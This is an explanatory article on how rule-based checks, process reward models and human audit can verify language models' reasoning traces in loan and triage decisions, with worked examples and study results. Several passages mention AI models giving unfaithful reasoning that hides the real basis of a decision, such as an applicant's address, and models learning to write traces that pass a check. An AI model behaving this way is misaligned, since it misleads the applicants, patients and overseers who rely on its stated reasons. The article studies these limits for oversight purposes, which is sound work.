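# What rule-based checks on written reasoning can and cannot catch in regulated decisions

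## Written reasoning, and three ways to check it

A language model that helps decide on a loan or sort patients in an emergency department can write out the steps that lead to its answer. Because those steps are text, a short program can test them against fixed rules. It can redo the sums, look for a missing step, or compare the limit in the text with the limit in the policy. These checks cost little to run and give the same result every time. They matter most where a mistake can seriously harm the applicant or patient, as in lending and emergency triage, both of which the European Union's AI Act lists as high-risk. People disagree about how much a passed check is worth. Some would rather train a second model to score each step, some would rely on a qualified person, and some doubt that the written reasoning is worth checking at all.

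### Two decisions

A lender judges an application against a credit policy, a written set of conditions that a borrower must meet. One common condition concerns the debt-to-income ratio, which is all monthly debt payments divided by monthly income before tax. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's help page *What is a debt-to-income ratio?* gives the example of a borrower who pays $1,500 a month on a mortgage, $100 on a car loan and $400 on other debts. These payments total $2,000, so with a monthly income of $6,000, the borrower's ratio is 33%.

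Debt-to-income limits differ by lender. Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) sets the limits for lenders who sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae. The maximum is 36% when a person underwrites the loan, or up to 45% if the borrower's credit score and savings are good enough, and 50% when the application goes through Fannie Mae's underwriting software. A program can easily apply these limits, but other parts of the page are harder to code. An instalment debt with more than ten months left always counts, but a shorter one counts only if the payments "significantly affect" the borrower's ability to pay, which somebody has to judge.

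AI already does part of this work. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong increase in European banks' use of AI between 2023 and 2024, including for credit scoring. In workshops on credit scoring and fraud detection, the European Central Bank's supervisory arm found that AI mostly supports a human decision on credit, though banks sometimes automate small retail loans entirely. A conventional scoring model produces only a number, so there is no written reasoning to check, but language models can produce prose. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that banks now let AI draft loan memos as well as score borrowers, often without updating their own rules. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the Canadian-American bank TD has an agent that gathers missing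 documents and verifies data for mortgage applications.

In emergency triage the decision is how urgently to treat a patient who has just arrived. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the scale that 94% of US emergency departments use. It runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5, and the nurse reaches a level through four questions in a fixed order:

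- A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
- B. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused, lethargic, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- C. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? Two or more give level 3, one gives level 4, none gives level 5.
- D. Are the vital signs outside set limits? For an adult these are a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

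The scale also combines counting rules with judgement. Two blood tests count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Deciding whether a situation is "high-risk" takes judgement, and the handbook puts nurses' accuracy on that question at about 43%, compared with 59% for the scale as a whole. The two studies it cites for the 59% come from Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, so American nurses may do better or worse. Either way, a reviewer can't simply assume that the nurse's triage level was right.

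AI tools may help with emergency department triage. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises an evaluation in which nurses using one more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

### Traces and logs

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model sets out the steps to its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "externalized reasoning" for any intermediate steps that an observer can inspect, whether in prose, in symbols or as a record of the tools the system used. Many current models routinely produce a trace. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, for example, describes "reasoning tokens", pieces of text that the model generates as it works through a problem.

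However, the text that a bank or hospital can store may not be the model's raw reasoning. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user concludes from the documentation that the company gives customers only a summary of the raw reasoning, except with its open model gpt-oss. If that reading is correct, a check on the stored text would cover only the summary.

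A log, unlike a trace, is an automatic record of events in a system, such as inputs, outputs, software versions and human overrides. For a loan, it might show that the application arrived at 14:02, which version of the model ran, that the output was "approve", and that a loan officer changed this to "refuse" at 14:20. Software writes these entries as the events happen. The model writes the trace itself, so the trace can be false even when the log is accurate.

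The literature uses these terms inconsistently, so traces and logs are easy to confuse. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), a design for business AI agents, separates the answer that a reader sees from an internal audit trail, so that a reviewer can inspect each on its own. It calls the internal record a "trace", but the record shows how the system assembled the answer, which makes it closer to a log. The "event traces" in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) are also closer to logs. That paper describes a program that checks them for missing stages and for cases that someone closed while an exchange was still pending. The program gave the intended verdict on all 26 made-up records, 21 of which were deliberately broken. The paper says explicitly that the program doesn't test the quality of anyone's explanation.

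### Three ways to check

A rule-based check is a fixed program that tests a trace for stated properties and returns pass or fail. The simplest ones look only at form. *CORTEX* (2026), a project on AI readings of chest scans, first keeps only the traces whose four stage labels appear in the right order, and then passes the survivors to an AI judge for scoring. Other checks reach the content, for instance by dividing $2,000 by $6,000 again. But a program of this sort needs its input in a predictable shape, and prose doesn't have one. Either the model must write to a template, or something has to turn the prose into data first. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, a test of how language models apply written rules to cases, took the second route. A language model extracted the claims from each trace, and a fixed program compared them with a reference prepared in advance. When people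 reviewed 360 of the resulting labels, they agreed with 84.2%. (A lender deciding a new case has no such reference, only its policy and the file.)

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a trace as right or wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the model's output, for a problem *x* and steps *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, as the probability that step *y*ₜ is correct given *x* and the steps before it. The model learns from examples in which people, an automatic procedure, or a mixture of the two have marked the first wrong step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between how faithful these labels are and how many a developer can collect. Developers also have to define what counts as one step, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) names as a separate requirement.

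The automatic procedure changes what the score means. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how a model continues the reasoning many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the known right answer. If six of eight do, the label is 0.75. Because the label measures the chance of reaching the right answer, a false step can score well. Suppose a trace puts the borrower's ratio at 30% when it is 33%. Both figures are under a 36% limit, so nearly every continuation will still end in the correct approval, and the false step will get a label close to 1.

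In a human audit, a qualified person reviews decisions and their records, before or after the decisions take effect. A loan officer does this when signing off on a recommendation, as does a senior nurse when rereading last month's triage notes. Fannie Mae expects lenders to run quality control before they fund a loan, and to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio if they discover a new debt before closing. An auditor can also check facts outside the text, by calling an employer or looking at the patient.

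### Three questions about one loan

A decision and its written reasoning, or trace, can be checked in three ways. The first is whether the decision is right. The second is whether the trace is valid, meaning that its steps are true and support its conclusion. The third is whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports what in fact produced the decision. People often mistakenly treat a good result on one of these checks as a good result on all three.

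Suppose the borrower has $2,000 of monthly debts and $6,000 of monthly income, and the policy's only rule is to approve debt-to-income ratios up to 36% and refuse higher ones. The model writes that the debts on file total $2,000, that income is $6,000, and that the resulting ratio of 33% is under the limit. It approves the loan. If the model actually reached its decision this way and the file is complete, the reasoning passes all three checks.

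Now suppose the model mistakenly writes 30% and approves because of that figure. The approval is still right, and the trace still shows what produced it, but the trace is invalid because one step is false.

A trace can also be valid and reach the right decision without being faithful. Suppose the arithmetic is correct, but the model approved the application because of the applicant's address and would have done so at any ratio. Reading the trace would not reveal this. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If someone rewrites the ratio in the trace as 60% and the model still approves the application, the trace is weak evidence of how the model decides.

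Finally, suppose that the borrower took out a second car loan last week, at $400 a month, and the file doesn't show it. The true ratio is 40%, and the approval is wrong. Yet each step is true, since the trace spoke only of debts *on file*, the steps support the conclusion, and the model did rely on them. (Had it written "the applicant's debts are $2,000", that step would be false and the trace invalid as well. A lot can hang on the wording.)

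*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) warns that reasoning traces can contain factual or logical errors even when the final answer is correct, which can be critical in law and medicine. Zhao and colleagues give an example of two traces that correctly reject the same claim. One rejects it for a missed deadline, although a valid waiver excused the delay; the other notes the waiver and rejects the claim because it falls outside the coverage. Across six models, an average of 40.2% of the correct answers that they could assess had incomplete grounds, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. The 40.2% is not the share of invalid traces, because completeness is a stricter standard than validity, and a trace that omits a required ground is incomplete even if everything in it is true. The figure does show that a correct answer guarantees little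 about the written reasoning that accompanies it.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Comparing methods requires both the catch rate, which is the share of faulty cases that a check flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that it flags. If a check flags three of four faulty traces and one of six sound ones, its catch rate is 75% and its false alarm rate is about 17%.

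Neither number means much alone, since a check that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. How common faults are also matters. If only 40 of 1,000 traces are faulty, the same check will catch 30, miss 10, and raise 160 false alarms, so someone has to read 190 flagged traces to find the 30 faulty ones.

Triage has the same trade-off. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and modelled what AI assistance might do per 10,000 emergency visits. They projected that, under assumed conditions, staff would miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness but needlessly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. They also caution that a tool can be good at ranking patients by risk without being better at the cut-off where staff must act, which is where catch rates and false alarm rates apply.

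"Faulty" also needs a definition. Catch rates for wrong decisions, invalid traces and unfaithful traces are different figures, and a method may do well on one and badly on the others.

### Where the positions part

Advocates of rule-based checks want fixed, repeatable tests, with verdicts that a lender or hospital can always explain. Others prefer process reward models because they think most reasoning errors don't break any rule that a programmer thought to write. A third group prefers human audit because a person can weigh circumstances and look beyond the text. Sceptics of written reasoning object to all three methods to the extent that they rely on that reasoning, which may have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

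Four questions about these checks are in dispute. The first is which errors each method finds and how many false alarms it raises. The second is whether a model's reasoning improves when its developers train it against a check, or pick models by their pass rate, or whether the model just learns to write what passes. The third is whether a loan officer or nurse who reads "passed" will trust the decision more than the check justifies. The fourth is a legal question, whether a stored trace marked as passed gives regulators and applicants the account of the decision that the law entitles them to.

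## The case for rule-based checks

Underwriters and triage nurses already have to follow written procedures, and their employers check that they do. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, apply the same idea to language models. If a model has to follow a policy and writes its steps in a consistent format, a few lines of code can show whether it skipped a required step.

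Advocates say rule-based checks cost so little that a lender can check every application instead of a sample. The verdicts are also repeatable. The record validators in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* produced byte-for-byte identical output files on a second run. A compliance officer can read the rule, disagree with it and get it changed, which is hard to do with a trained model. When a trace fails, the reason is specific, such as a debt of 1,500 in the file that appears as 1,050 in the trace.

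However, a pass covers only what somebody thought to test. Leng and colleagues accept this and compare their checks to unit tests in software. A program can pass all its tests and still have a bug in a part that no test reaches. So the case for rules depends on how many of the important errors rules can describe.

### Six kinds of rule

A format check tests whether the trace has the expected parts in the right order and whether the ratio field contains a number. It finds few substantive errors, but the other checks depend on it because a program must locate a calculation before redoing it.

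A completeness check looks for the steps that the procedure requires. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) prompts a model to identify the patient's complaint, extract the vital signs and other clinical facts, and then choose the applicable branch of the Emergency Severity Index. A program could check for an entry for each step. But the required entries have to depend on the branch. Patients are assigned Level 1 at the first question, so a rule that always required four answers would reject sound traces in the most urgent cases.

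An arithmetic check recalculates. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) gives a plain example from clinical-trial reports. Where a table cell shows a count *n* and a percentage, and the group has *N* members, the program computes 100*n*/*N* and compares the result with the percentage on display, under stated rounding rules. Units need a rule of their own. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which sorts the mistakes that models make in medical calculations, separates bad arithmetic from the use of a value without the necessary change of unit. A model that treats a yearly income as a monthly one can divide perfectly and still get a debt ratio twelve times too low. (People make unit errors too. The prompt template in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) has the "F" for Fahrenheit after the heart rate.)

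A source check compares the figures in the trace with those in the file. This is harder than it sounds because the same number can appear in several places. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* describes an example from Barclays' 2024 annual report. One table gives £36 million as the bank's allowance for losses on UK retail mortgages in "Stage 1", an accounting category. Another table, on adjustments for economic uncertainty, gives £36 million as the total for retail mortgages and £7 million for Stage 1. A program that searched for the right value, year and unit would accept either table. To be safe, the rule has to name the exact table, row and column, or the exact field in a loan file.

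A policy check applies its own version of the rule to the inputs. The share of a policy that a lender can check this way varies. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) used a language model to extract every requirement testable against the text of an application from the 90 paragraphs of Erste Bank's corporate lending policy. Five runs gave 34 to 36 rules each, and 33 rules appeared in all five. Many of the other paragraphs define terms or specify who must approve what.

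The last kind of check tests whether the decision agrees with the stated reasons. For example, it catches a trace that puts the ratio over the limit and then approves the loan. It can't detect whether the stated reasons actually produced the decision, so a trace that gives good reasons passes even if something else did.

### One loan and one patient

Suppose an applicant earns 4,000 a month, pays 1,500 a month on existing debts, and asks for a loan that would add 300 a month. The policy allows total debt payments, including the new one, of up to 43% of income. The model writes that income is 4,000 and debts are 1,500, computes 1,500 / 4,000 = 37.5%, writes that this is under 43%, and approves the loan. It has left out the new payment, which brings the ratio to (1,500 + 300) / 4,000 = 45%, so the policy requires a refusal.

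Suppose an adult arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever. The monitor records a blood oxygen level of 89%, but the model copies it as 98%. The model identifies no need for a lifesaving intervention and no high-risk situation. It predicts that the patient will need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which count as two kinds of resource, so it assigns level 3. It then compares the vital signs with the limits and keeps the patient at level 3 because 98% is acceptable. The correct reading of 89% is below the limit of 92%, so the procedure requires reconsidering the level and perhaps moving the patient to level 2.

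| Check | Loan | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Pass | Pass |
| Completeness | Pass: income, debts, ratio, limit and decision are all there | Pass: all four questions have answers |
| Arithmetic | Pass: 1,500 / 4,000 is 37.5% | Pass: blood tests and an X-ray make two |
| Match to source records | Pass: the file shows 4,000 and 1,500 | **Fail**: the trace has 98%, the monitor 89% |
| Policy rule | **Fail**: the policy's formula gives 45% | Pass, if the program uses the trace's reading |
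| Reasons agree with decision | Pass: 37.5% is under 43% | Pass: the reasons support level 3 |

Five of the six checks pass the loan, and a programmer could easily have written the policy check to pass it too, by only comparing the ratio in the trace (37.5%) with the limit (43%). The policy check catches the problem because it uses the whole formula, including the new payment, and takes the inputs from the application. A stricter completeness rule that required a line for the proposed payment would also have caught the omission.

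Whether the checks catch the oxygen error also depends on where the program gets its numbers. If the policy check reads the monitor's 89% instead of the trace's 98%, it fails the trace as well. But if a nurse had typed 98 into the record by mistake, the trace would pass all six checks. Even a correct failure doesn't determine the patient's level, because an abnormal reading only obliges the nurse to reconsider. A rule can require that somebody reconsidered, but it can't establish whether they came to the right conclusion.

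The program that caught the loan error had to work out the right ratio itself, so there is no good reason to ask a language model to do a calculation this simple. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a popular test of medical calculation, similarly argues that the test mostly measures whether models can remember formulas and do decimal arithmetic, when it should measure whether they choose the right calculator and enter the right values. A lender could likewise use a calculator for the division and keep the model for reading payslips and bank statements. Rule-based checks would still be needed, but more of them would be source checks and fewer would check arithmetic.

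### Traces designed for checking

Leng and colleagues trained a model to write traces that are more regular than prose and look like the record of a computer program running. Each step has a name from a short list specific to the task, and shows its input and output. No code runs, and the model does the work of each step itself, so a step can contain any text. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it first on examples that Claude models generated, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format.

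The main test was a cleaned-up version of MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical quantity. Some tasks use a formula, while others use a score, where the model goes through a list of rules and adds up the points. The prompt supplies the formula or the rules, so the complaint about remembering formulas doesn't apply.

The researchers then wrote audits by hand, each a short query on the trace. The audit called "one eval_rule step per rule" compares the number of rules the model listed at the start with the number of steps in which it evaluated a rule. If the model listed five rules but evaluated four, the trace fails. This check requires neither medical knowledge nor the correct answer.

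On the rule-based scores, 14.0% of traces failed this audit. The final answer was right in 21% of the traces that failed and 47% of those that passed. Out of 1,000 traces, then, 140 fail, and about 111 of those have wrong answers. The other 860 pass, and about 456 of those have wrong answers. The audit therefore catches about a fifth of the wrong answers (111 of 567) and also flags about 7% of the right ones (29 of 433). The table applies the same calculation to other audits from the study.

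| Model and audit | Traces that fail | Right answers among failures | Right answers among passes | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, scores: one evaluation per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% | 20% | 7% |
| Trained model, scores: points add up | 20.3% | 26% | 48% | 27% | 12% |
| Trained model, formulas: arithmetic is correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% | 47% | 49% |
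| Claude Sonnet 3.5, scores: one evaluation per rule | 15.8% | 18% | 43% | 21% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores: one evaluation per rule | 1.6% | 33% | 31% | 2% | 2% |

These rates exclude traces that the audits could not score because the model failed to produce a usable list of rules. They also measure wrong answers rather than invalid traces. A model can skip a rule that would have added no points and still get the right total, and the audit is correct to flag that trace. So some of the 7%, and possibly all of it, consists of real faults that did not change the answer.

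A catch rate of one fifth is modest for a single rule, but the rule is only a count and takes almost no computation. The last row of the table is more worrying for advocates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf model that the researchers prompted with two worked examples, almost always evaluated every rule it had listed but still got most answers wrong. Leng and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in carrying out the individual steps of a properly laid-out solution, which a check on structure can't detect.

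### Why the arithmetic audit predicted so little

The arithmetic audit on the formula tasks failed nearly half of all traces, but those traces reached the right answer as often as the ones that passed. The audit required exact equality, while the benchmark accepts any formula answer within 5% of the target, according to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*. If a model computes a body mass index as 72 / 1.75² = 23.5, the step fails the audit because the exact value is 23.5102…, yet the answer is well within the tolerance. Rounding like this probably caused many of the failures, so the result doesn't show that arithmetic is unimportant.

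Sums mattered for the rule-based scores because the benchmark requires an exact match, so one wrong point made the answer wrong. Traces whose points didn't add up were right only 26% of the time on these scores.

The remedy is to tell the program how much rounding to allow, as the clinical-trial check does, but lenders need to set that amount carefully. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025), a test of financial reasoning, allows each figure to be off by up to 5%, based on the thresholds below which auditors usually treat an error as immaterial. In the loan example above, a model that wrote 43% instead of 45% would be off by about 4.4%, so its arithmetic would pass and the applicant, now exactly on the limit, would wrongly get the loan. Near a cut-off, the tolerance has to be much smaller than the difference that would change the decision.

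### Learned audits

Someone has to write each of these audits by hand for each task. Leng and colleagues also tried what they call a typicality audit, which doesn't require this work. It keeps only the sequence of step names from each trace and fits a simple statistical model of which sequences are common. It uses no information about which answers are right. The idea is that a model doing a routine task should follow a routine path, so an unusual path suggests something went wrong.

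On the formula tasks, with the statistical model that separated the traces best, the most typical third of traces had the right answer 97% of the time and the least typical third 72%. On the rule-based scores, the corresponding figures were 57% and 32% with a model that only counted step names. The middle third gets no verdict. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, however, the pattern disappeared on the rule-based scores, and the typical traces did somewhat worse than the atypical ones, though the difference could be chance. If a model usually gets the answer wrong, its typical traces are likely to be wrong too.

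This kind of audit also loses some of the advantages of rules. A reviewer who reads "The trace evaluates four of five rules" knows where to look, but one who reads "The trace has an unusual sequence of steps" does not. The second finding would also be a poor explanation to give an applicant.

### How far the medical results carry

The trained model was small, and the study dates from 2025. Current models are far stronger and may skip fewer steps, in which case this kind of audit would find less. The answer key is another weakness. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) notes that later reviews found many of the original MedCalc-Bench answers to be wrong, ambiguous or impossible to compute. Leng and colleagues corrected the answers for one calculator, the Glasgow Coma Scale, but other errors may remain. Random errors in the key would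 tend to make the audits look less informative than they are.

The closest newer test comes from medicine, though it isn't a replication. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 correct runs in which an AI agent, or in some cases a script, looked up patient records and placed orders. Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs and planted one error in each. The errors included the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, and a missing laboratory test.

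Two rule-based programs took part, and they checked different things. The benchmark's own grader applies rules to the orders that the agent submits. It accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory lookup, because the final order looked the same. The other, stricter program goes through the steps. It checks the patient's identity, the dose, whether the required test came before the order, whether the values the agent reports appear in the record, and whether the agent placed the orders it claims to have placed. This step checker and a group of AI judges together flagged 97% of the planted errors.

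That figure is encouraging, but the test conditions favored the rules. Ghafouri used the step checker to select the correct runs, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them. The errors were also mostly of types that its rules cover. And much of the program's input is a record of actions and database responses, which is closer to a log than to a model's written reasoning. This may be a reason for a hospital to check both the log and the reasoning.

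### Evidence from finance

A lender has no answer key for a new application. *Thinking Costs Tokens*, a Royal Bank of Canada study (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026), introduces a "label-blind" checker that works without one. It checks that the model's cited sources exist, that the numbers come from them, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the units, company and period match. If a draft answer fails, the system can attempt to repair it or try another draft.

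On 1,000 questions about financial reports, the system with the checker reached about 44% accuracy at the largest budgets, compared with about 40% for a single call to the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. The checker may not account for all of that four-point lead, because the system also had a planning step that the single call lacked. At a budget of 1,500 tokens, the system had room for only one draft and no repairs, so the checker couldn't replace a bad draft, but the system still scored 24% to the single call's 20.6%. The planning step probably explains that lead, and it may explain most of the lead at larger budgets too. The study shows that a bank can build such a checker but provides little evidence of how much the checker helps.

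*FINCHAIN* tests intermediate steps more directly. It covers 58 financial topics, from compound interest to crypto finance, with five question templates for each. Every template includes code that computes each step and the final answer, so a program can find where a model's figures differ from the correct ones. Xie and colleagues ran 26 models from 2025 or earlier. The best got about 85% of final answers right, while the highest score on a combined measure that mostly reflects the steps was about 67 out of 100.

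A correct step loses points if its wording differs from the reference, so the gap between 85 and 67 doesn't mean that a fifth of the right answers had bad reasoning. Formatting can also affect the score, because the program finds the steps by searching for labels such as "Step 1". Xie and colleagues list this sensitivity among their limitations. The questions are also synthetic and supply all the inputs, whereas with a real loan file somebody would first have to find them.

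### Right answers from wrong computations

Some AI systems answer questions by writing a database query, which a program can check more thoroughly than prose. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose seven properties that the record of such a computation should have:

- It states the choices that matter, such as which records to include.
- A program can run it.
- It refers only to tables and columns that exist.
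- Its operations match what the user asked for, so that an average isn't a sum.
- Running it again on the same data gives the same result.
- The final answer follows from the result.
- A reviewer can inspect it.

They tested a narrower version on 100 database questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, using three styles of prompt. The model got 20, 22 and 24 answers right, and 11, 13 and 11 of those came from computations that failed the checks, or 35 of 66 (53%) in total. The samples are tiny. The checker also compares each query with a reference query, so it fails some that are merely written differently, and the true share of bad computations is probably lower by an unknown amount.

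An error in reasoning can be serious for a lender even when the answer is right. Suppose a query adds up an applicant's debts but doesn't exclude closed accounts. If the first applicant has no closed accounts, the total is correct, and testing it doesn't reveal the error. The next applicant has two closed accounts, so the total is too high and the lender refuses the application. A rule that checks whether the query excludes closed accounts catches the error on the first application, before it harms anyone.

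Rules of this kind check structured fields, though, not meaning. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, whose event-order checker gave the intended verdict on all 26 made-up records, also describes two programs that check the content of finished records. They gave the intended verdict on all 33 and all 42 of their test records, respectively. One of the 42, based on the Barclays figures, was a trap in which the claim's text called for the Stage 1 allowance while the structured fields consistently pointed to the adjustment total. The program accepted the record, as the researchers expected, because the fields agreed with each other. The programs' designers wrote the test records themselves, so the perfect scores show that the code does what they intended, but not how often real errors would take these forms. These two programs don't judge the quality of explanations either.

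### When the reasoning is prose

A lender that buys its model from someone else may not control how the model writes, and some reasoning doesn't fit a template. In these cases, a language model can translate the prose into logic for a fixed program to check. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this one step at a time. For example, it turns the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" into a formula, then uses a solver, a program that tests logical consequences, to check whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. Charlie's birth year of 2005 isn't enough alone, so a language model proposes a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The step then follows. If no acceptable premise supports a step, or the step contradicts an earlier one, the trace fails the check.

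Traces that passed reached the right answer more often than traces overall: 94% against 76% on a set of logic puzzles, 84% against 81% on biomedical questions, and 87% against 80% on tax law. But few traces passed. Only 15% did on the tax questions, which are the closest of the three to a lending policy. These figures imply that the method flagged about 90% of the wrong tax answers and about 84% of the right ones, so a reviewer would have had to read 85% of all the answers. Some of the right answers it flagged may have had faulty reasoning, but a step also fails when the system can't translate it, which may happen even when the reasoning is sound.

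Voboril's system at Erste Bank also lets the language model apply the rules. On 11 real corporate applications, it flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about and found some that reviewers had missed, such as missing collateral. One of its two misses came from an application that listed covenants, which are conditions on the borrower, from an earlier loan. The model couldn't determine which loan they belonged to. It also raised false alarms, which Voboril didn't count. The rules are explicit and a person can read them, but a model decides whether each one holds, so the same file is no longer guaranteed to get the same verdict every time. *VeryTrace* (2026) instead uses fixed checks for the reasoning it can formalise and a language model for the rest.

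All these systems are weakest at extracting the right values from the text. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared a fixed checker with three other methods on scientific claims. The fixed checker had the best catch rate where it could extract values reliably, and it was the only method that could supply the correct value. For formation energy, it caught only 31% of the errors, while asking the model the same question eight times and flagging disagreement caught 67%.

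Lenders and hospitals are better placed than chemists in this respect, at least for numbers. Income, debts and oxygen readings usually have their own fields in the file, and an institution that can set the template can require the model to put them in named fields too. Entries that call for judgement are harder. A program can confirm that the model entered "not high-risk" in a field, but the reasons for that conclusion will still be in prose.

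## The case for models trained to score each step

Suppose a triage model enters "not high-risk" for a 58-year-old man and gives these reasons: he has sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back, but his heart tracing is normal, so a heart attack is unlikely. Each fact matches the record, and no required field is empty. A nurse would still object, because this sort of pain can also come from a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and such a tear can kill within hours. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of error detection in medical reasoning, describes much the same mistake, in which reasoning about acute chest pain considers only the heart and omits the aorta and clots in the lungs.

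Advocates of process reward models argue that errors of meaning are too varied for anyone to list in advance. A programmer could add a rule for chest pain, but it wouldn't cover a patient with a headache or a swollen leg. A model trained on thousands of labelled steps might recognise a bad one that nobody thought to describe. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* reports a general form of the triage mistake, in which models fixate on the patient's main complaint and don't take in the rest of the evidence, and every field in such a trace can be correct.

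Lending has errors of meaning too. Suppose a borrower has eight payments of $600 left on a car loan. Under Fannie Mae's rules, a debt with so few payments left counts only if the payments significantly affect her ability to pay. The model writes that they don't, because she earns $4,000 a month, and leaves the debt out of her debt-to-income ratio. But the file contains her employer's notice that her contract ends next month. The conclusion is unsound even though the income figure and the arithmetic are right.

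Rules can also mark a sound step wrong because of its wording, as *FINCHAIN*'s scoring does. *C-MIG* (2026), a method for training models on clinical diagnosis, describes stricter rewards that credit a step only if it contains the right answer word for word.

### Where the step labels come from

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers put a marker after each step of the training traces and train the model to score the step at that marker. In a new trace, a step that scores below a threshold, often 0.5, counts as wrong.

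Training labels can come from people, from continuations of the trace, or from an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to mark each step. Human labels are expensive because every step needs one, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* rates process reward models as far more costly than models that score only the final answer. An AI judge is cheaper, but *C-MIG* points out that its competence limits the quality of its labels.

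Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared all three sources of labels by training a seven-billion-parameter model on each and giving each model two tests. In the error-finding test, the model had to locate the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. In the selection test, another model answered each question eight times and the process reward model picked one answer.

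| Source of labels | Solutions in training | Error-finding score | Right answers after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels worked best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The order reverses for selection, shown in the last column, but the differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any of the three, at 66.2%. Still, a developer who looked only at selection would have chosen the labels that were worst for finding errors. Selection is scored by the number of right answers, so a model can do well at it without detecting bad steps.

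### When a bad step ends well

Continuation labels can reward a false step that still leads to the correct outcome, like the debt ratio of 30% that should have been 33%. Zhang and colleagues add that the label depends heavily on the model that writes the continuations, since a strong model may recover from an error and a weak one may make mistakes after a sound start. Sound early steps in a hard case can therefore get bad labels.

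Their own labelling rule counted a step as correct if even one of eight continuations reached the right answer, and stricter thresholds made the resulting models worse at both tests. This rule would work badly for loans, because a random choice between "approve" and "refuse" is right half the time, far more often than a guess at a mathematics problem. If eight continuations from a nonsensical step ended in random choices, the chance that all of them would be wrong is 1 in 256, so the step would almost always count as correct. With five equally likely triage levels, the chance that all eight would be wrong is still only about 17%.

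The error-finding test includes 521 solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. These matter most to a lender or hospital that can already check answers. A model trained on an older public set of continuation labels located the wrong step in about 4% of them, and one trained on human labels did so in 33%. To improve on this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the continuations and an AI judge agreed on the location of the error, which removed about 60% of an initial data set. Of the two models they trained with this filter and released, one located the wrong step in 56% of the 521 solutions and the other, with 72 billion parameters, in 66%.

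### From step scores to a verdict

A loan officer needs one verdict on the trace, so the step scores must be combined into a single number. Suppose the car-loan trace has four steps: the income (0.95), the list of debts (0.90), the claim that the car payments don't matter (0.30) and the comparison with the limit (0.95). The minimum is 0.30, the average 0.78, the product 0.24 and the last score 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the trace fails if the minimum or the product is used and passes if the average or the last score is used.

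*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), a study of when a system should withhold an answer, records all four and uses the product by default. For checking decisions, the minimum seems the most natural choice, because one false step can invalidate the conclusion. An average can stay high despite a bad step, and the product falls as steps are added, even when each scores well. Twenty steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.36.

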